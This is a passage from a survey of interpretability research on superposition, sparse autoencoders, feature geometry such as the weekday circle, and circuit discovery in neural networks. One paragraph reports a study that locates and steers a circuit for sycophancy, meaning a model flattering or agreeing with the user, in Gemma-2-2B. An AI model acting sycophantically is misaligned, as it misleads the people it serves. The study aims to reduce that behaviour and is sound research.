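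In the second row, interference helps, because features 1 and 2 each raise the other's readout by exactly the amount the bias subtracts. Neighbouring positions therefore suit features that tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models put such features at right angles if there is room and side by side if there isn't, while features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained models to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of internet text, and found that they arrange words so that interference between active features is often constructive. The usual account of interference as noise to filter out comes from data in which features are independent, whereas words in real text are correlated.

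The toy model also produces regular shapes on a larger scale. For a version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself. The fractions cluster at values such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, features must separate into groups of this kind, each spread evenly over its own subspace. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the shapes were partly peculiar to their model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a model with a quadratic function in place of ReLU. According to Shi and colleagues, such a model tends to produce one large block of overlapping features instead of many small shapes.

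### A formal criterion for superposition

Elhage and colleagues also gave a formal criterion, by which a linear representation is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. The matrix is invertible exactly when different lists of feature values always produce different activations, so weighted sums of the activations can recover every feature.

Read literally, the criterion counts too many cases as superposition. When the five features are always active, the toy model represents two at right angles and gives the others columns of zeros. WᵀW then has 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it isn't invertible, even though this is the standard example of a model *without* superposition. WᵀW can't be invertible when there are more features than dimensions, whatever the model has learned.

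The criterion works better if W includes only the features that the model represents. In this example, the dot products of the two remaining columns form the identity matrix, which is invertible. The dot products of an opposite pair in one dimension form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is not invertible, and neither is the pentagon's matrix. Elhage and colleagues judge whether a model represents a feature by the length of its direction, which is usually close to either 1 or 0. If the length is 0.3, someone has to decide whether the feature counts as represented.

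Even the restricted criterion doesn't always match the definition of superposition as more features than dimensions. If a three-dimensional layer represents only two features, in opposite directions, the matrix for that pair is not invertible, although the layer has fewer features than dimensions. The criterion also doesn't require the features to be recoverable from *h*. If two features share the same direction, *h* contains only their sum, and no decoder can determine which of them is active.

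Shi and colleagues adopt a definition from Prieto and colleagues that deals with this last problem. It requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other feature's, and that a single decoder recover all the features to within a chosen tolerance. This excludes two features with the same direction but includes the earlier pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which Elhage and colleagues' criterion excludes. Shi and colleagues' own abstract describes superposition as representing more features than dimensions, which would also exclude this pair.

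### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the earlier layer of ten neurons, and dot products show why. Suppose two neurons represent cats in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and cars in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The second neuron outputs 0.8 for a cat and 0.6 for a car, so it is polysemantic. The first also responds to both, with opposite signs. But the dot product of the two directions is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so WᵀW is the same as if cats and cars each had their own neuron. If a picture contains both, the activations are (−0.2, 1.4), and their dot product with the cat direction is 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1, the correct value for the cat. Compared with giving each feature its own neuron, this rotates both directions by the same angle, which changes what each neuron responds to but not the dot products.

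This standard example requires neurons that can output negative numbers, which the neurons in InceptionV1 can't. Suppose activations are never negative and are the sum of the active features' directions. Two directions at right angles then can't share a neuron, because a shared neuron would make their dot product positive. Neurons can still be polysemantic without superposition in Elhage and colleagues' sense. If two features have the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), both neurons respond to both features, and weighted sums of the activations still recover each feature exactly. But these two features are in superposition by the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, because their directions overlap.

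Superposition does imply polysemanticity. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to more than one feature.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Because the weights are random before training, several features may start out strongly connected to the same neuron. Noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activations, can then preserve this overlap. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settle at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), which also summarises the study, calls these overlaps "collisions".

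This *incidental polysemanticity* is another case where the definitions conflict. The layer has fewer features than dimensions, but two features that use only the same neuron lie on a single line, so the restricted matrix is not invertible.

A network may also compute with combinations that look odd to an observer, such as *x* + *y* when the task is to multiply *x* by *y*, or represent something without using a direction. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. So a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to both cats and cars can't infer that the network has too few neurons.

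### Computation in superposition

A network has to compute new features as well as store old ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input feature, and found that it could do this with neurons shared by several features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how far such sharing can go for simple logic. Their inputs are *n* features, each on or off, with at most *s* on at once. The task is to compute the AND of every pair, which is on when both features are on. A neuron with a weight of 1 from each of two features and a bias of −1 computes one AND, so the obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

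Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, again with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are on. They read off "cat AND car" by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both. If both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If "cat" is on but "car" is off, a neuron in this group outputs zero unless its subset includes another active feature. Few of the subsets do when few features are on, so the average stays close to zero.

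The number of neurons this takes depends on the permitted error ε and on how the inputs arrive:

- If every input feature has its own neuron and *s* is fixed, the required number of neurons is 1/ε² times a power of log *n*.
- If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it is about √*n*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The abstract gives a weaker bound of about *n*<sup>2/3</sup>.
- For a logical circuit with many layers, errors would build up, so Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct them. The network then needs about *n*<sup>2/3</sup>*s*² neurons in each layer and twice as many layers as the circuit. It works for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which the circuit stays sparse.

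These bounds describe what happens as *n* becomes very large, and a million features may not be enough for them to apply. Shi and colleagues note that the first bound contains the eighth power of log *n*, which is about 25 billion for a million features. An error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, giving 2.5 trillion neurons. The obvious design needs only 500 billion, so the construction would save neurons only if the constant left out of the bound is small.

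Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on any such construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a network that can compute any list of *k* ANDs, in any order, given the right weights. The ANDs can be ordered in *k*! ways, so the weights need roughly *k* log *k* bits to specify the list. A layer of *m* neurons has about *m*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, *k* can be at most about *m*²/log *m*. By contrast, the number of sparse features that *m* neurons can store grows exponentially with *m*.

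Hänni and colleagues' construction computes about *n*²/2 ANDs with roughly √*n* neurons. This doesn't break the limit, because the construction always computes the same list of ANDs, so its weights don't have to encode which list to compute. Researchers may therefore give very different answers about how many features a layer can hold, depending on whether they mean features it can store or compute, and on whether the computation is fixed in advance.

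They may also differ over what counts as representing a feature linearly. Hänni and colleagues distinguish three senses. In the weakest, some weighted sum of activations is always higher when the feature is on than when it is off. Their own definition requires the sum to be within ε of 1 when the feature is on and within ε of 0 when it is off, for every input. The toy model's sense allows a ReLU after the weighted sum and requires only a small average error, so the pentagon can qualify despite its mistakes. Features that are linear in the weakest sense may be of little use to the next layer. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of such features, no single layer can make their AND linear even in that sense, because the "on" and "off" cases can be arbitrarily close together.

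Hänni and colleagues also prove that an observer can read off the AND of every pair of inputs, with a small error, from a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights. This layer has a feature for every pair if any readable function of the input counts as a feature, but it may have none of them if a feature must play a part in later computation. They conclude that a successful probe may be only weak evidence that a model uses a concept, and they extend the warning to latents found by sparse autoencoders.

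Showing that training produces computation in superposition is harder than showing that such computation is possible. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that the network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the network's design mixed the features slightly into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

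Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the task without the mixing. When they trained it on squared errors, it again handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons. Squared errors therefore didn't produce superposition in this computation, although they do in the toy model of storage.

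### Who supplies the features?

In all these results, the researchers supply the features and train the toy model to reproduce them. In a trained language model, researchers can observe *h* but have to infer both *x* and W. The mathematics shows that superposition is worthwhile for a network that needs many sparse features and combines them by addition, but not that a real network's activity consists of such features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

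Even in the toy model, the features that the experimenters supply can differ from the variables that the model represents. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the model six features in three pairs, with both features in a pair always active together. When the features were very sparse, the model represented all six. When they were less sparse, it represented only the sum of each pair, (*a* + *b*)/√2, and discarded the difference. Somebody who could see only that trained model would probably count three features instead of the six supplied.

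The equation *h* = W*x* assumes that a model's features form a dictionary for its activations, meaning that each activation is the sum of every feature's direction multiplied by its value. Two other common assumptions, that each feature is a single number and that a weighted sum of activations can recover it, don't guarantee this. An interpretability researcher has devised a counterexample in which both hold but the features don't form a dictionary.

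A hypothetical language model has 1,000 features for animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", in a space of only 50 dimensions. The space also has 50 directions for attributes, such as size and furriness, and each animal's direction is a fixed combination of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to recall facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions, such as to work out that a furry animal may cause trouble for someone with an allergy. The size direction also represents the size of houses and economies. Random directions in 50 dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√50, or 0.14, so a circuit can pick out "elephant" with tolerable interference as long as few animals are active at once.

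The model has 1,050 features if we count everything its circuits use. When the text mentions an elephant, we can correctly describe the activation either as "1 × elephant" or as a weighted sum of all 50 attributes, such as 0.3 × size − 0.2 × furriness and so on. Each description accounts for the whole activation, so if we put all 1,050 features in one dictionary, with the values that the circuits read, they add up to twice the activation.

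Halving all the values would correct the total, but "elephant" would then have the value 0.5, while the circuit that recalls facts about elephants reads a value of 1. If a diagram of the model's circuits had only attributes as nodes, it would need 50 connections to describe the simple elephant circuit, and if it had only animals, it would need up to 1,000 for any circuit that reads size. If it had both at half strength, each circuit would get half its input from the feature it reads and the other half from many features of the other kind.

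Several readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant. If "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the model can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes, or distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same ones. On this view the attributes are the real features, because they can vary independently, and "elephant" is just a common combination. The researcher accepted that the model couldn't attach arbitrary attributes to an elephant, but replied that "elephant" is still special because particular circuits read that direction. Those circuits would be very hard to recognise if described only in terms of attributes.

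Both sides agree about the imagined model's activations, weights and behaviour. They disagree about whether a feature is something that can vary independently or something that a circuit reads. The mathematics of superposition doesn't settle this, because it takes a list of features as given. The example doesn't show that real models work this way, but the researcher guessed that they often do, since a language model contains many circuits and there is no obvious reason for them all to divide up the activations in the same way.

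He suggested looking for circuits first, by splitting the weights into simple parts, and then inferring the features from the directions those parts read and write. This reverses the order in *Zoom In*, so it would need a definition of "circuit" that doesn't mention features.

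## Experiments: do different methods find the same features and circuits?

Researchers need a method that reliably finds either features or circuits in a trained network before they can infer one from the other. If "feature" and "circuit" refer to definite things in the network, different methods that work should find the same ones.

When methods disagree, the network may have a definite set of features that the methods find imperfectly, or there may be several equally good ways to divide it up, with no fact about which is right. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since methods can share a bias.

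### How a sparse autoencoder learns its latents

Most of the experiments on features use sparse autoencoders. The encoder turns a layer's activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, one for each latent, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction *d* and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations as x̂ = b + Σ f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>, where *b* is a constant. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the squared difference between *x* and x̂ plus a penalty, λ Σ f<sub>i</sub>, which discourages large values and so keeps most latents at zero. A common variant called TopK has no such penalty and instead keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input. Training doesn't take into account what a latent means or whether the network uses it.

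Researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). Some latents were "dead", or never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Their share was 2% in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which therefore had roughly 12 million working latents.

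### The same data with different random seeds

The simplest test of an autoencoder is to train it again from different starting weights, which depend on a number called the *random seed*. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two autoencoders each had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

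Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and usually close to 0 for random ones in a space with this many dimensions. Each latent has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both directions gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

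Autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Adding more seeds slowly increased the share of latents with a counterpart, but with nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Judging by the trend, this figure would probably level off above zero.

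Many of the unshared latents look meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could predict fairly well which passages activate the latent. The closest latent in the other autoencoder responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

The overlap grew with longer training and shrank with larger dictionaries. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty shared more latents than TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, which may partly explain why one study found matching latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

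Both explanations of the disagreement can account for these results. If the features are real and training gets stuck at different imperfect solutions, longer training should increase the overlap, as it did. If there is no single correct list of features, larger dictionaries should differ more, and they did.

In a much larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and estimated how often each latent has a close match in another run (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). The average was about 75%, which isn't directly comparable with 42% because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

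Removing a given number of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents respond more often to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

But Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents lie in a region of activation space that recurs from run to run, even though their individual directions do not, so they aren't just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same flat field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. The region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise one autoencoder's unstable latents by their directions, which did almost as well on another autoencoder.

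Runs can disagree about the directions in this region even when there is a right answer, so their disagreement does not show that the directions are arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same pattern from artificial data in which they had planted features. The autoencoders recovered the region that contained the planted features but not the individual features.

Mathematical work supports this caution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that a sparse description of some activations is guaranteed to be unique only under certain conditions, for example when no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. It is poorly understood whether trained autoencoders meet these conditions, and the usual encoder may be too simple to find the right description even when one exists. Shi and colleagues review proofs that training can settle on the wrong features, but they point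 out that each proof applies to a specified model and doesn't show that every trained dictionary fails this way.

Disagreement between seeds is therefore only weak evidence against the features being real. The evidence would be stronger if autoencoders trained with different seeds reconstructed activations almost perfectly and still shared few latents, because several decompositions would then fit the network equally well. If the features are real, better methods should converge on directions that later layers use.

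### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. If autoencoders find canonical units, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and enlarging it further should add no new ones.

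"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, using a method called *stitching*. This method adds a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller autoencoder was missing some of the latent's information. If it gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it.

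The autoencoder with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", but the autoencoder with 768 latents has nothing close to it. In all, 657 of the larger autoencoder's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, so small autoencoders miss some features.

Larger dictionaries also divide up the same information differently. In earlier work at Anthropic, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues found that latents can also combine. For example, an autoencoder might learn one "regg" latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "egg", because the sparsity penalty rewards using fewer latents at once.

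To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions that a first one had learned. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and describes each direction with about four of them. The first autoencoder's latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-SAE latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

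The components account for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The rest may be error in the second autoencoder or something specific to Einstein that none of the components contains. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

The components may be the network's real features, which the penalty causes large dictionaries to combine. If so, a better penalty might recover them. Alternatively, "Einstein" and "scientist" may both be legitimate units at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

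Researchers could help to decide between these interpretations by replacing the Einstein direction with the sum of its components while the model answers questions about him. If the answers stayed the same, the later layers would seem to need only the components. If the model still treated him as a famous German scientist but could no longer name his theories, some part of it would be using "Einstein" as a unit, like the elephant circuit in the imaginary model with 50 attributes.

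### Networks with random weights

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how easily people or language models can describe its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

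Heap and colleagues took 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one from examples. The language model then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in other passages activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The test could give low scores, because scores fell almost to chance when they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest model, the random versions also scored lower than the trained one.

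A likely reason is that text is sparse before any network processes it. Most words are rare, and a random network responds to the same word in a similar way each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for a word even when the network has learned nothing about it. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random layers preserve sparse structure in their inputs, and some evidence that they increase it.

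They did find one difference between the trained and random models. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, latents in later layers still respond to only one or a few tokens.

Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and mostly one dataset, and they don't claim that autoencoders miss what trained networks have learned. But their result undermines the argument that latents are easy to describe and so must be the network's own features. Hänni and colleagues' proof about random layers weakened the evidence from probes in a similar way.

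The trained network may still have features of its own that the scores don't distinguish. Or the autoencoder may mainly be sorting text into categories, as it would for almost any network. To tell which, researchers could take the categories that an autoencoder finds in a random copy, locate the corresponding directions in the trained network, and intervene on them. If the trained network's own latents predicted the effects of interventions much better than these borrowed categories did, those latents would be describing something the network had learned.

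### Days of the week on a circle

A latent has only one direction, so no single latent can capture a feature that needs two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such features. Like Bereska and Gavves, they excluded anything that splits into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might. They also excluded combinations of features that are never active together.

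"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the activations reconstructed from each group. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did the same in another. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. They moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in the layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday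 questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features they could interpret. Their definition of such features is purely statistical, and they had to relax it into a matter of degree to apply it to real activations.

Other researchers have reported more of these curved arrangements, called *manifolds*, including a helix for numbers. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the geometry of a counting task. According to Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an autoencoder can capture a manifold either with a small group of latents that together span the space containing the whole curve, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch of the curve. Two runs could therefore learn different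 latents for the same circle without either being wrong, which may explain part of the disagreement between seeds.

Finding a circle doesn't show how the model computes with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model represents months in a circle, but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six places around the circle. The features it uses for the addition repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12, which suits ordinary decimal arithmetic. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving an activation around the circle changes the month the model starts from, whatever method it then uses to add.

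The circle may come from correlations between words rather than from calendar arithmetic, since such correlations produced cyclical structures in the word-list models of Prieto and colleagues.

It is also unclear whether the space between the days means anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that points between two days might represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). When they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between. Steering in layers close to the output had smoother effects, which may be why an earlier study concluded that the circle was continuous.

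Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but moving it equally far in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a sentence left open which of two days it meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it to a point between the two days.

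Gupta and colleagues also examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the activations formed seven clusters. They concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. Days are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might give a different result.

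These experiments look like progress towards a correct description of something real. Several models arrange the same seven points in the same order, and researchers could settle by experiment whether the space between the points meant anything. But it isn't obvious how many features there are. The seven states could be seven features or one two-dimensional feature. The circle shows which days are neighbours and the seven states explain the effects of steering, but neither explains how Llama adds. If every later part of the model treated the activations as seven separate states, there would be a strong case for describing them that way. If some parts responded only to which day it was and others to its position on the circle, there would be no single answer for the whole model.

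### How many circuits one behaviour has

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. The earlier three-neuron network also computes XOR when its pixels are either 0 or 1. Neuron A computes "left and not right", B computes "right and not left", and C computes "A or B". A different algorithm for the same task would check that at least one pixel is bright and that they aren't both bright.

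Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

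These totals depend partly on how one counts. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit leaves it perfect, so some of the 85 presumably contain others. But preferring smaller circuits still didn't single out one explanation. As the width of the two middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

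The problem extends beyond XOR to a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This suggests that some of the extra explanations come from spare capacity.

Anyone can inspect every weight in these networks, so if each network has one real mechanism, the usual tests for circuits are too weak to identify it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Counting how many explanations still pass as the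 tests become stricter would help distinguish these possibilities. If only one passed, the old tests were too weak, but if several passed every reasonable test, the network would have no single circuit for the task.

A mechanism can be described without using a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention researchers in the 1990s who grouped the activations of recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, into a limited number of states. They described each network by how inputs move it from one state to another, rather than as a set of connected parts.

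Language models have too many possible circuits to check, so researchers score each connection by its effect on a sample of prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that this method gives unstable results in GPT-2 small even when the effects are measured exactly, because a connection can matter a lot for one prompt and little for another. It left open whether the changing circuits share a stable "functional core".

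*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) suggests that better methods can remove some of this instability. It used a modified scoring method that found more consistent circuits across different samples of prompts, and these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as before. But prompts built on different sentence templates activated different circuits for the same task, so "the circuit" for a behaviour may be several circuits.

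*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports even greater stability in image classifiers. Its method repeatedly deletes random parts of the data used to find a circuit. Across 40 runs with different seeds, the circuits found for each of 100 kinds of image overlapped by 97% on average. The method is therefore consistent with itself, but another method might consistently find a different circuit.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied parts of the method that researchers could reasonably choose differently, such as how to disable a connection, how to measure success and how large a circuit to allow. The circuits changed, but less than random circuits of the same size, scoring 0.27 on a measure of instability compared with 0.42 for the random circuits.

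Circuits with different connections can also have nearly the same effect. *CircuitSteer* (2026) twice built a circuit for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in Gemma-2-2B. Only 58% of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both. Yet the steering directions derived from the two circuits had an average similarity of 0.97 and reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount. This agreement comes partly from the method, which averages over many latents and so hides differences between individual connections.

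Circuits in language models therefore carry real information, but their boundaries depend on the method used to find them. If there is a definite mechanism, the connections that appear under every defensible choice of method should produce the behaviour by themselves, which researchers could test directly. If several circuits each produced the behaviour but the connections they shared did not, it would be hard to call any one of them *the* circuit.

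### Networks trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how the network is trained. At each step of training, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it was harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

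The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform it while every other part stayed fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

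One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides how many brackets are needed to close a list, which may be nested in another. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

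Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce a frontier model or fully explain one. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some nodes were still polysemantic, especially in circuits for more complex tasks.

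A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

These results could mean that dense models contain similar circuits that overlap because of superposition, and that sparse training makes them visible. But sparse training forces the model to have few connections, so the small circuits may be a product of the method and weak evidence about ordinary networks. The shared mistake on long lists is some evidence that dense and sparse models work alike, though different mechanisms could produce the same mistake.

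Gao and colleagues also linked sparse models to a dense one with *bridges*, which translate activations from one model to the other. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Bridges would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train several sparse models from different seeds, link them all to the same dense model, and compare their circuits for one task. The sparse models should converge on the same circuit if the dense model has a definite one. If their circuits differed but controlled the dense model equally well, it would be difficult to say which one the dense model contained.

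## Statements and exchanges: what each camp takes a model to be

Suppose several sparse models controlled the same dense model equally well, but through different circuits. Some researchers would keep looking for the dense model's real circuit, and others would conclude that it never had one. Their reactions would depend largely on what they already thought a neural network was. The camps have set out these views in papers, interviews and arguments on internet forums.

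### A small network that imitates a larger one

Elhage and colleagues offered the most influential picture, suggesting that the networks people train are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On this view, a feature is in effect a neuron of the imagined larger network, and interpretability is an attempt to reconstruct that network from the smaller one.

This view depends on two claims. *Decomposability* means that people can describe a network's activations in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on each other's values. *Linearity* means that these features are directions. Elhage and colleagues consider decomposability more important, because without it, understanding any part of a network would require keeping the whole network in mind.

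Their main argument for linearity is about how networks are built. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has its own direction; otherwise, the network needs extra layers to recover it. Directions are therefore an efficient format for information that the next layer needs, but this argument gives less reason to expect them elsewhere.

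Elhage and colleagues wrote that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be, and that even examples of non-linear representations can be redescribed as linear ones with "more exotic features". This caveat makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to test, because its supporters can answer many counterexamples by choosing different features, unless something else has already determined what the features are.

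In notes that Anthropic published in July 2024, Olah was more specific about what would refute the picture. He wrote that features with several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays, would require little change to most interpretability work, but that if features didn't behave linearly, it would be "back to the drawing board".

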